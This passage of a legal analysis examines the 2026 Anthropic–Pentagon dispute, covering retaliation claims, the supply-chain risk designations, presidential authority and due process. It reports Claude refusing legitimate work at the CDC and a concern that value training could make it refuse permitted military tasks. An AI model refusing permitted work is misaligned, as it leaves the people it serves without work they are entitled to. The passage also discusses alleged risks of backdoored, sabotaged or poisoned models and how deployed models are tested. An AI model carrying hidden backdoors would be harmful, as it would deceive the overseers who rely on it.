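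Trump's complaint about Anthropic's terms of service also supports the government's position, because a president angry only about a contract could have made the same complaint. But such a president would have had less reason to call the company's employees "Leftwing nut jobs."

Trump and Hegseth most likely acted because they disliked Anthropic's terms, its public defiance and its politics, and they probably did not try to separate these reasons. Mixed motives favor Anthropic under the retaliation test, because it had to show only that speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted anyway. The government had no example of how it would treat a supplier that refused the Pentagon's terms quietly, because no supplier is known to have done so.

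Amodei blamed more than his public statements. In a message to employees dated February 27, which The Information later published, he wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its red lines. The insults in the order fit this political explanation at least as well as anger over the February statements.

Punishing a company for its political views or its lobbying can also violate the First Amendment, and Anthropic argued that the government had done both. Lin did not decide either argument because the retaliation claim was enough. She ruled for Anthropic on that claim against every defendant except the four that had taken no part. The ruling covered agencies such as NASA and HHS, which had taken only interim steps.

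### The agreement with OpenAI

Hours after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman wrote on X that it covered the department's classified network and included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. He said the Pentagon agreed with both principles and that its law and policy already reflected them.

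These principles sound very close to Anthropic's two restrictions. If the Pentagon really gave OpenAI the same terms it had refused Anthropic that day, the terms are very unlikely to have been the reason for the ban, and speech, politics or personal dislike is a much more likely reason.

But OpenAI's principles differed from Anthropic's restrictions in important ways. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. A commander can be responsible for using such a weapon without making each of those decisions. On surveillance, Anthropic was worried about things the law allows, such as buying Americans' location records in bulk. A principle that only reflects current law would not stop that. Hegseth's January memorandum had called for "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts, so the Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's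 principles because they added little to the law.

Amodei took roughly this view. He told employees that the "safety layer" to which OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed was "safety theater," and that much of their messaging was "just straight up lies." He was writing about a rival on a very bad day for his company, so he was not neutral. But if he was right that OpenAI had accepted weaker limits, that supports the government's claim that Anthropic's terms were the obstacle.

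Altman had also publicly sided with Anthropic, on CNBC on the morning of the order, and the Pentagon signed with his company, OpenAI, anyway. Officials were evidently willing to overlook some public disagreement from a supplier that accepted their terms. But Altman had said much less than Amodei, and the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude that night, so its treatment of OpenAI is weak evidence of how it would have treated a company that criticized it as persistently as Anthropic had.

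Lin did not rely on the comparison. The government cited Amodei's message as further evidence that Anthropic was hostile, but she found nothing to suggest that officials knew of it when they made the designation on March 3. The message cannot have influenced the order either, because Amodei sent it afterward.

### The appeals court's different conclusion

The judges in Washington were more receptive to the government's account. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the Section 4713 designation and described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had exceeded no statutory or constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The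 title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech."

This is hard to reconcile with Lin's ruling on the other designation. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day during the same dispute, and he was probably not punishing speech with one and responding only to contract terms with the other. The disagreement may not last. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive branch.

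The two courts' rulings are easier to reconcile on the order itself, because the D.C. Circuit did not rule on it. A judge could believe that Hegseth would have designated Anthropic even if it had stayed silent, and still doubt that Trump would have banned it from the entire government in that case. The Pentagon's objection to the contract terms gives a reason for the designation, but the ban also needed a security reason that applied to agencies outside the military.

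## Did a security risk justify a ban across the government?

In the order, Trump accused Anthropic of putting "our National Security in JEOPARDY" but did not say how. The government's only written analysis of the danger is a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the first business day after the order. Emil Michael prepared it to support the supply chain designation. The Pentagon's file on the designation contains one earlier assessment, a vendor's preliminary due diligence report from February 26, but Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

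Judge Lin rejected the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in August, but the D.C. Circuit accepted a version of it in September.

### The Michael memorandum

Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that with Claude the Pentagon would rely on a "black box controlled by a hostile party." According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he raised three technical dangers. Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. Anthropic might also supply a model with hidden biases or backdoors (secret features that let someone control or weaken a system). Finally, Claude might "drift," or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

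Any AI company could pose these dangers in principle, so Michael also had to explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its competitors. He said the Pentagon could no longer trust it. He wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an "unacceptable national security threat." In his account, the risk grew as Anthropic insisted on its restrictions, asked for an approval role in operations and became hostile in the press, and grew again when its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

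Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an AI news site's account of the appeals court's opinion, gives more detail on that last episode. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company had told Palantir it was concerned about Claude's role in American forces' capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

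A commander could reasonably be uneasy about a supplier that asks such questions in wartime. But Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use it had questioned. His other reasons for distrust were positions the company had taken openly, in negotiations or in the press. He gave no example of Anthropic tampering with a model, and the government has not produced one since.

### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

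Anthropic answered the technical claims with sworn statements from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business. The government did not rebut them.

| Michael's claim | Evidence before Lin |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic could shut Claude down or change it during an operation | Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and after that it cannot access, alter or stop it |
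| A model could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new model before the department approves it |
| Claude could drift as Anthropic adds data | A deployed model is static and cannot change or degrade on its own |
| The Pentagon cannot trust Anthropic | The company passed an 18-month security vetting, and the government identified no attempt to interfere with operations |

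The first and third claims rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works. Anthropic can't send out an update that changes the copy of Claude already on the Pentagon's systems, as the maker of an ordinary program often can. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon then tests and installs in place of the old one. A fixed model becomes dated as the world changes, but that is a different problem from the one Michael described.

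The evidence on hidden changes is less conclusive. Testers give each new model prompts that imitate the work the Pentagon wants it to do, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon also said it was auditing the Anthropic software it already had for malicious or accidental intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. The tests and the audit are good evidence that the models in use were sound, though no set of test prompts can cover every possible situation.

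These statements came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. But the Pentagon runs the systems and does the testing, so it was well placed to contradict them. Instead, its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their argument.

### From sabotage in mid-operation to a tampered model

On March 17, Michael told the court in a sworn declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning," meaning that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behavior into a future model. They wrote that real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern."

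Lin treated the change as a sign that the security explanation was a pretext. Michael may instead have learned from Anthropic's evidence that his first fear was unfounded. In that case, Hegseth had designated an American company a national security risk largely because of a technical mistake that one conversation with its engineers could have corrected.

The concern about future models is much more serious. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, because by then AI would be "totally different from the AI of today." A military that keeps the model it has already tested will soon fall behind. To keep up, it has to accept new models from Anthropic repeatedly,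 and Anthropic decides how to train each one.

The danger could also arise without any plot. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, and it believes that Claude should not select targets on its own or monitor Americans in bulk. Training meant to discourage those uses could also make Claude refuse similar tasks that the contract allows, such as ranking possible targets for a human officer. The model might pass every test and then refuse an unusual request in combat. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Even an expert with the whole model cannot reliably predict how it will behave in every case. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had an innocent explanation, but Claude was still refusing legitimate government work.

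This would be a sound reason for the Pentagon to prefer a supplier that shares its views on military AI, but it is weaker support for treating Anthropic as uniquely dangerous. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and every company that sells such a model trains it where customers can't observe the process. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it could have kept the current one while it investigated its doubts.

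Anthropic's openness is also evidence against secret tampering. A company planning to sabotage the military's models would have had good reason to accept all lawful uses, keep quiet about any objections and stay on the classified systems. Anthropic instead told the Pentagon which uses it opposed and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

### The "very close" email

Michael's conduct after he wrote the memorandum is also hard to explain. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei the email saying they were "very close." He had gone over the matter with the Pentagon's lawyers. He thanked Amodei for sending the latest draft quickly, wrote that he was running out of time, and appears to have attached revised contract language. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day.

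Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic hostile and the risk it posed unacceptable. Lin found the two positions "wholly inconsistent." She admitted the email as evidence of pretext even though the Pentagon had not included it in its official record. She said she would have reached the same result without it.

More charitably, Michael may have thought that Anthropic's terms were the main danger and that a signed contract would remove most of it. The designation would then have been meant to protect the Pentagon if the talks failed. But this reading doesn't fit the government's later argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If Michael had believed that in March, a deal would have left the Pentagon exposed to the danger he had just described.

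The government's later interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, raised the same doubt for Lin.

### Why the Section 3252 designation failed

Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a global technology industry had left the military open to attacks through its suppliers. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, secretly give it harmful functions or otherwise subvert it. Such systems include those used for intelligence or military command and those built into weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the potential attackers as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements."

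A designation lets the secretary exclude a supplier without the usual debarment procedure. In exchange, Congress and the Pentagon's own regulations require several steps first:

1. The secretary consults procurement officials, who make a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.
2. The secretary finds in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
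3. The secretary notifies committees of Congress, explaining which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work.

Michael argued that the two restrictions gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and that this "triggers the legal definition." Lin held that the company did not fit the definition at all. In her view, Congress was aiming at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, which have little in common with an open disagreement over contract terms. She wrote that if a supplier became an adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions, the law would no longer limit the secretary.

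The government asked Lin to defer to the Pentagon's predictions about risk. Courts usually defer on such questions, and predictions of sabotage rarely come with proof. But Lin said that even with the greatest deference, she needed some stated basis for suspecting a covert act, and she found none.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating Anthropic's contract at the time, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over AI assessments after reorganizations in 2025. Lin answered that the regulation still named the intelligence office and that Michael had not said its under secretary was unavailable.

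The speed of the process strengthened Lin's view that Hegseth had decided first and looked for reasons afterward. He announced on a Friday evening that Anthropic would be designated, Michael produced the supposed factual basis on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The government compared this to *Biden v. Texas*, a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court let an official reach a result he had favored from the start. Lin noted that the official in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

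The government's most practical argument concerned subcontractors, since ending the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic would not keep Claude out of other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules already restrict some subcontracts. The rule she cited is an imperfect answer because it applies only to companies that the government has already excluded or is moving to exclude, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. Her stronger point was that the Pentagon had never explained why ordinary measures would fail.

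Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic was an easier case. The government conceded that no statute supported it, but argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin rejected this defense because Hegseth had stated the ban without qualification and made it effective immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Even a valid Section 3252 designation would have been much narrower, since the regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its government work.

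Lin set the designation aside rather than only sending it back to the Pentagon for better documentation. By then her injunction had suspended it for five months, and the government had not shown that the suspension had harmed national security.

### How the Pentagon won under Section 4713

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems, or having contractors use Claude there, created a risk covered by the law.

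The 2018 law behind the second designation defines supply chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that "any person," not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that the definition does not require a bad motive, writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions.

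Anthropic repeated that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company influences Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Under this reasoning, ordinary training done in good faith can count as manipulation, so it no longer matters much that Michael was wrong about deployed models.

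The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable alternative. He chose "a clean break" over the delay, cost and uncertainty of investigating every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. The majority addressed the subcontractor problem more directly than Lin did, but it was also generous to the Pentagon, which could have started with its most sensitive systems and had given itself up to six months to remove Claude in any case.

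Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to avoid giving it advance notice. The court held that any error was harmless because the company received the supporting materials on March 19 and responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential."

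At the hearing in May, Henderson said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," and called the designation "a spectacular overreach." In her later dissent, she argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the terms the law lists it with, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." She thought it should therefore cover only deliberate and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

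She also warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

Her warning seems to describe the ruling's logic correctly. Every large AI company trains its models to decline some requests, so each could be said to manipulate its product and deny some of its functions. The Pentagon would still have to find that the risk was significant and that milder measures would not be enough, but the majority did not apply the second requirement strictly. In practice, the main protection for other suppliers would be the Pentagon's reluctance to lose their products.

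### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, and that her decision did not control its review of a broader law. Both courts could be right about their own statutes, because an honest supplier with its own ideas about how its product should behave might be a risk under the 2018 law without being an adversary under the 2010 law.

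The courts also differed in how closely they examined the Pentagon's reasons. Lin compared the stated fear with what officials knew and did, and found that they did not match. The majority deferred much more to Hegseth and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, treated balancing the risks of a new technology as his responsibility. The same three judges had been similarly cautious in April, when they refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

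The statutes cannot explain the disagreement over Hegseth's motive, so at least one court has probably misjudged the evidence on that point.

Supporters of the government prefer the appeals court's approach. In a response to Lin's August ruling, Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agreed with her that the words "national security" must not end judicial review. But he repeated the institute's argument that a company whose technology is in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations." Even if the Pentagon is entitled to insist on this condition, a supplier that refuses it is not necessarily a security risk.

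### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to hear the case again. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments in the petition:

- The majority's reading of the 2018 law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive.
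- Hegseth avoided the required notice by claiming urgency in "a single conclusory sentence," and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- An American company received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations," which under earlier D.C. Circuit decisions are usually entitled to notice first.
- The majority found no retaliation even though Hegseth had publicly attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology.

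The first argument will probably matter most to companies other than Anthropic, because it would protect suppliers that openly disagree with the Pentagon. On the last one, the full court would have to choose between the panel's view of the evidence and Lin's.

The petition was still pending when Morse wrote about it on November 20. Until a court or the Pentagon changes their status, the Section 4713 designation remains in force and the Section 3252 designation does not. If the full court takes the case, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment while it decides, but that would not by itself suspend the Section 4713 designation.

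### From Pentagon systems to every agency

Even if the D.C. Circuit is right that Claude poses a risk in the Pentagon's systems, that does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using the model. The majority was deciding only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Michael's memorandum concerned warfighting, and Section 3252 does not let the secretary exclude a supplier from other agencies.

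Trump's order covered every agency and every use. If he had limited it to national security systems, including those at civilian agencies, he could have relied on much the same reasoning as the Pentagon. A few civilian agencies do work that resembles the Pentagon's. The Energy Department maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department have intelligence offices.

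The best argument for including civilian agencies in the ban is that they may be easier targets than the Pentagon. Anthropic cannot reach a model on the Pentagon's systems, but its safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect some activity as it happens and intervene. The Pentagon tests each model in detail, while a small civilian office probably lacks the staff and expertise to do so. Civilian agencies also hold sensitive information. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people, many of whom had security clearances. If the government has good reason to think a supplier might tamper with its models, it would be odd to protect only weapons systems and not personnel files.

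This reply makes a broad review of Anthropic's products reasonable, but it depends on a reason to suspect tampering, and the D.C. Circuit gave none. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but worried that the company's training might limit what Claude would do for the military. That worry has little to do with stealing or corrupting personnel files. For most civilian work, the comparable risk is that Claude declines a request, and an employee can then use another model or do the task by hand.

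The commercial safeguards are not unique to Anthropic. An agency worried about a company that can monitor or block its prompts would have to look at every AI service it uses, and could ask for a version without those controls. Officials would also need to know which systems contained sensitive data. The government gave Lin no such assessment for the civilian agencies.

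## Did the president have the authority, and was Anthropic owed a hearing?

A president needs legal authority to act, even with a sound security reason, and the government usually has to hear from a company before barring it from federal work. Anthropic sued over both points. In August, Judge Lin ruled against the company on presidential authority and in its favor on the lack of a hearing. According to Parloff, she had asked no questions about either issue in court on July 30 because she thought the lawyers had briefed them well.

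### The rule from the steel mills case

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could stop production. The Supreme Court blocked the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. No statute authorized the seizure, and the Court rejected the argument that commanding the armed forces let Truman seize private property at home. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

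Anthropic argued that Trump's order was ultra vires, meaning beyond his legal power. Trump had cited no statute, only his role as commander in chief, which does not obviously cover software at the Treasury. Endrias and Rozenshtein had made much the same criticism in Lawfare within days of the order. At the July hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said the government conceded that the order did not rest on any statute.

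James Harlow, for the government, told Lin that each official acts under separate authority and that the president has powers the secretary of war lacks. A reasonable defense of the order can start from that point, since the Constitution puts the president in charge of the executive branch and agency heads already decide which software their employees use. If each of them could drop Claude, the president can arguably tell them all to do so. Such an order is much closer to ordinary management than taking over a steel mill. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), which Lin cited on the Pentagon's freedom to choose contractors, the Supreme Court compared the government to a private buyer that may decide whom to deal with.

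This defense works better for Trump's instruction to stop using Claude than for his statement that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Since *Perkins*, Congress has passed detailed laws on how agencies choose suppliers, so a president who bars one company from competing for any future contract may be acting against Congress's will.

Anthropic cited four provisions of those laws, two for the Pentagon and two parallel ones for civilian agencies. Agencies must generally buy through full and open competition. One provision in each pair lets an agency exclude a particular company from a competition to keep an alternative source of supply, if the agency head finds that certain conditions are met. The other lists when an agency may skip open competition, such as when the need is urgent or only one company can supply the product.

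A permanent ban on one company at every agency does not fit any of these exceptions well. But the provisions concern how agencies make particular purchases, so a defender of the order could say that they do not address a president's general instructions. Agencies could also lawfully reach a similar result by requiring every bidder to accept all lawful uses, as the administration's draft guidelines propose.

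### Why Anthropic lost on presidential power

In her March ruling for the Northern District of California, Lin called the issues this claim raised "novel" and did not decide them, because Anthropic was already likely to win on speech and fair process. In August she rejected the claim in one paragraph of her 59-page opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

She objected mainly to how Anthropic had argued the point. The company had mentioned the four provisions "in passing," as examples, and was not suing for a violation of any of them. That left its case incomplete under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The Supreme Court held that a claim that the president exceeded his powers under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Otherwise, every presidential mistake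 about a statute would violate the separation of powers.

Anthropic therefore had two options. It could have sued over a specific procurement statute, as in *State v. Su* (2024), which Lin cited. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that President Biden had exceeded his authority under a procurement law when he set a minimum wage for federal contractors' workers. Or Anthropic could have shown that the Constitution gave Trump no power to issue the order. Lin wrote that it had to show he "clearly exceeded" any "background constitutional authority" he had. Brief references to the four provisions and to Congress's control of spending were not enough.

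Lin held that Anthropic, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the order lacked any basis in statute or the Constitution. She did not identify such a basis herself, so this holding is much narrower than one that a president may ban a supplier by decree.

Anthropic might have done better with a more developed constitutional argument. In *Dalton*, the Supreme Court distinguished *Youngstown*, the steel case, because Truman's government had conceded that no statute authorized its action. If Mongan was right that Trump's lawyers conceded the same, Anthropic's case was closer to *Youngstown* than to *Dalton*. The constitutional argument would probably have been strong against the permanent ban on business and weak against the instruction to stop using Claude. Lin did not consider the two separately.

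Losing this claim did Anthropic little harm, because its other constitutional claims also covered the same order. The loss could matter more to the next company, because a president who gave a plain business reason, left out the insults and let the supplier reply first would avoid most of the problems Lin relied on.

### When a company is entitled to a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law," and corporations count as persons for this purpose. A court first asks whether the government has taken something the amendment protects, and only then what procedure the government owed. Nobody has a right to win a federal contract, so Anthropic had to show that it had lost something else the amendment protects.

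It relied on a rule known as "stigma-plus," under which damage to reputation counts as a loss of liberty if it comes with the loss of a legal right. The rule goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that she should have been told beforehand and given a chance to respond. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Court explained that the disgrace alone would not have been enough, but the notices had also taken away her right to buy alcohol.

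For a government contractor, the equivalent right is to be considered for contracts on the same terms as other companies. The D.C. Circuit applied this idea nine days before Lin's final ruling, in a case about Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer of lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances for self-driving and driver-assistance systems. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without first showing it the evidence or letting it respond. Garcia (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that this violated the company's right to due process.

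The Pentagon did not dispute the harm to Hesai's reputation. It argued that the company had lost no legal right because it could not name a contract, grant or loan it was about to seek. Companies on the list cannot get Pentagon contracts, Homeland Security contracts or Energy Department funding, and Garcia answered that losing the chance to be considered was enough. The Court in *Constantineau* likewise had not asked whether the woman planned to buy alcohol.

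Garcia held that before the Pentagon makes such a decision final, it must tell the company what it intends to do, disclose the unclassified material it is relying on, and let the company respond. The D.C. Circuit had already required these steps for groups that the State Department labels foreign terrorist organizations and, in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), for a presidential order that blocked a company from buying four others.

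Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance and Best Value Awards* (2026) describes the decision as requiring a process before the Pentagon lists a company. The law firm adds that from 2027, contractors cannot supply certain products that include listed companies' goods or services. A listing will then affect subcontracts as well as direct sales, much as the supply chain designation did for Anthropic.

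A company can still lose such a case by arguing the wrong theory. Four days before the Hesai decision, the drone maker DJI lost a due process challenge to the same list. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, explained that DJI had argued only that the stigma largely kept it out of its trade, not that it was automatically excluded from government contracts. DJI had lost some large customers, and several states had stopped their agencies from using its drones. But it was still the market leader, and an expert had told a congressional commission that it held 90 percent of the global consumer market.

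### Applying the rule to Anthropic

Anthropic would have faced the same problem as DJI if it had relied only on damage to its business, since most of its sales are private and its revenue was growing. In March Lin drew on both theories, writing that debarring a company from government contracts deprives it of liberty and that the measures threatened to cripple Anthropic. By August she needed only the theory on which Hesai had won, and she left the other undecided.

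It was easy to show that Anthropic had lost a legal right. From 3:47 p.m. on February 27, the terms of Trump's post barred the company from competing for work at any federal agency, which it had been free to do that morning. Hesai's exclusion was narrower, covering some of the business of three departments.

The stigma is slightly harder to attribute to the order alone. Lin relied mainly on the supply chain designation, which officially labeled Anthropic an adversary, and treated Trump's statements as adding to the harm. Courts might regard "Leftwing nut jobs" as political abuse rather than a finding of fact, but Trump also wrote that the company was putting American lives at risk, which is a serious accusation against a supplier with a Top Secret clearance. In March Lin found that each of the three measures, including the order, implicated a protected interest.

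In March, government lawyers argued that Anthropic had not lost the right to pursue its trade because it still had private customers. Lin answered that a company can lose that right without losing its whole business. By the summer, the lawyers were arguing that Anthropic had suffered no real loss, because the record did not show that every agency had obeyed before her injunction. She thought the instructions Trump and Hegseth had given agencies mattered, not how quickly the agencies followed them.

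To decide what procedure the government owed, Lin used the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about ending a worker's disability benefits. A court weighs three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the procedure used, and the value of better safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of providing more procedure.

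Lin accepted that Anthropic had a significant interest in its reputation and its access to federal work, and that the government could have one in meeting a genuine and urgent need to protect national security. Whether Anthropic was owed a hearing therefore depended largely on the risk of a mistake. The Pentagon's error about Anthropic's access to running models made that risk obvious for the supply chain designation.

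It is hard to say what Anthropic would have corrected if it had been heard on the order itself. According to Parloff, Lin told Harlow at the July hearing that she saw no record made by the president about any threat from the company. When Harlow mentioned the Pentagon's documents, Lin asked how she could know that Trump had seen them. Harlow told her to judge the post on its face. Anthropic could not have answered evidence that nobody had collected, but with notice of the order it could at least have asked why an agency with no military work had to stop using Claude.

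On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum and warned that it could lose its work with every agency. A defender of the order might call that sufficient notice, but Hegseth did not tell the company what evidence he had against it, only what it had to sign, and he had no authority over civilian agencies' purchasing. In the same meeting, he raised the possibility of forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon. Lin thought the contradiction between these threats showed how little real notice Anthropic had received.

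### The government's case for acting first

The government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. Lin gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, which the group could move abroad if officials warned it. In the Hesai case, the Pentagon argued that a company with advance notice could hide its ties to a foreign government by spinning off assets or concealing who owned it. Garcia found this too general because the Pentagon had not explained how notice would help Hesai, a publicly traded company it had already listed once.

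The urgency argument was even weaker in Anthropic's case. In March Lin noted that the Pentagon had used Claude for more than a year under the terms it now opposed, and planned to keep using it for up to six more months. The only deadline came from Hegseth's ultimatum. As for the ban on use by the rest of the government, she found no sign of "any risk, much less an urgent one." The government later raised concerns about future versions of Claude, but these were not urgent either, because the Pentagon could have heard from Anthropic before installing one.

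The lawyers also argued that Anthropic had enough remedies afterward. It could ask the Pentagon to reconsider the supply chain designation, challenge the designation under the Administrative Procedure Act (the main federal law on how agencies make decisions), or sue for breach of contract. None of these was much use against Trump's wider order. The Pentagon gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal the designation, but neither Trump nor any civilian agency offered an appeal of the order.

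Contract claims against the government usually go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. Lin held that Anthropic's claims did not belong there because the company was challenging a policy that shut it out of future work, not trying to collect on old contracts. Money would also have been a poor remedy, since some agencies had paid almost nothing for Claude.

The government's remaining argument, which concerned only the designation, was that following Section 3252 satisfied due process. The statute sometimes lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could often use the law without advance notice, for example against foreign companies with no constitutional rights or in a real emergency. But Anthropic was an American company with a large federal business. The Pentagon also had trouble claiming that secrecy had prevented it from giving notice,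 since it later filed its entire record on the public docket.

The D.C. Circuit has not been entirely consistent about late hearings. In September a different panel excused the lack of advance notice for the Section 4713 designation because Anthropic had later seen the materials and replied. In the Hesai case, Garcia had refused to assume that an earlier response would have changed nothing, even though the company had not identified what new evidence it would have offered. The cases may differ because Hegseth had Anthropic's reply before he refused in June to change his decision. But he had publicly called that decision final in February, so a later reply probably had less chance of persuading him than an earlier one. The September reasoning could not excuse the lack of a hearing on Trump's order, because Anthropic never got a later chance to answer it.

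### How ordinary debarment works

Lin called the order a "permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process." Ordinary debarment follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules.

| Step | Ordinary debarment | The order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds | The agency needs a recognized cause, such as fraud, a serious breach of contract or other evidence that the company is not a responsible supplier | Trump attacked Anthropic's terms of service and politics and cited no recognized cause |
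| Notice | The agency writes to the company, proposing debarment and giving its reasons | Trump announced the finished decision on Truth Social |
| Reply | The company generally has 30 days to submit evidence and argument | Nobody invited a reply |
| Disputed facts | If important facts are genuinely in dispute, the company can usually present witnesses and question the agency's | No fact-finding |
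| Decision | An official responsible for debarments decides on a written record and explains the result | Trump gave his reasons in a post of about 200 words |
| Length | Usually no more than three years, and the company can ask for less | No end date |

The rules also allow officials to debar a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company. An agency that wanted to debar Anthropic would have needed evidence that the company could not be trusted to perform its contracts, and openly insisting on a contract term is poor evidence of that.

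Ordinary debarment is still harsh, because a company generally cannot win new contracts once an agency has proposed debarring it, even before the company replies. In urgent cases an official can suspend a company immediately while an investigation continues, but the suspension is temporary and the company can soon contest it. If Trump's advisers really feared sabotage, they could have asked an agency to suspend Anthropic and gather evidence.

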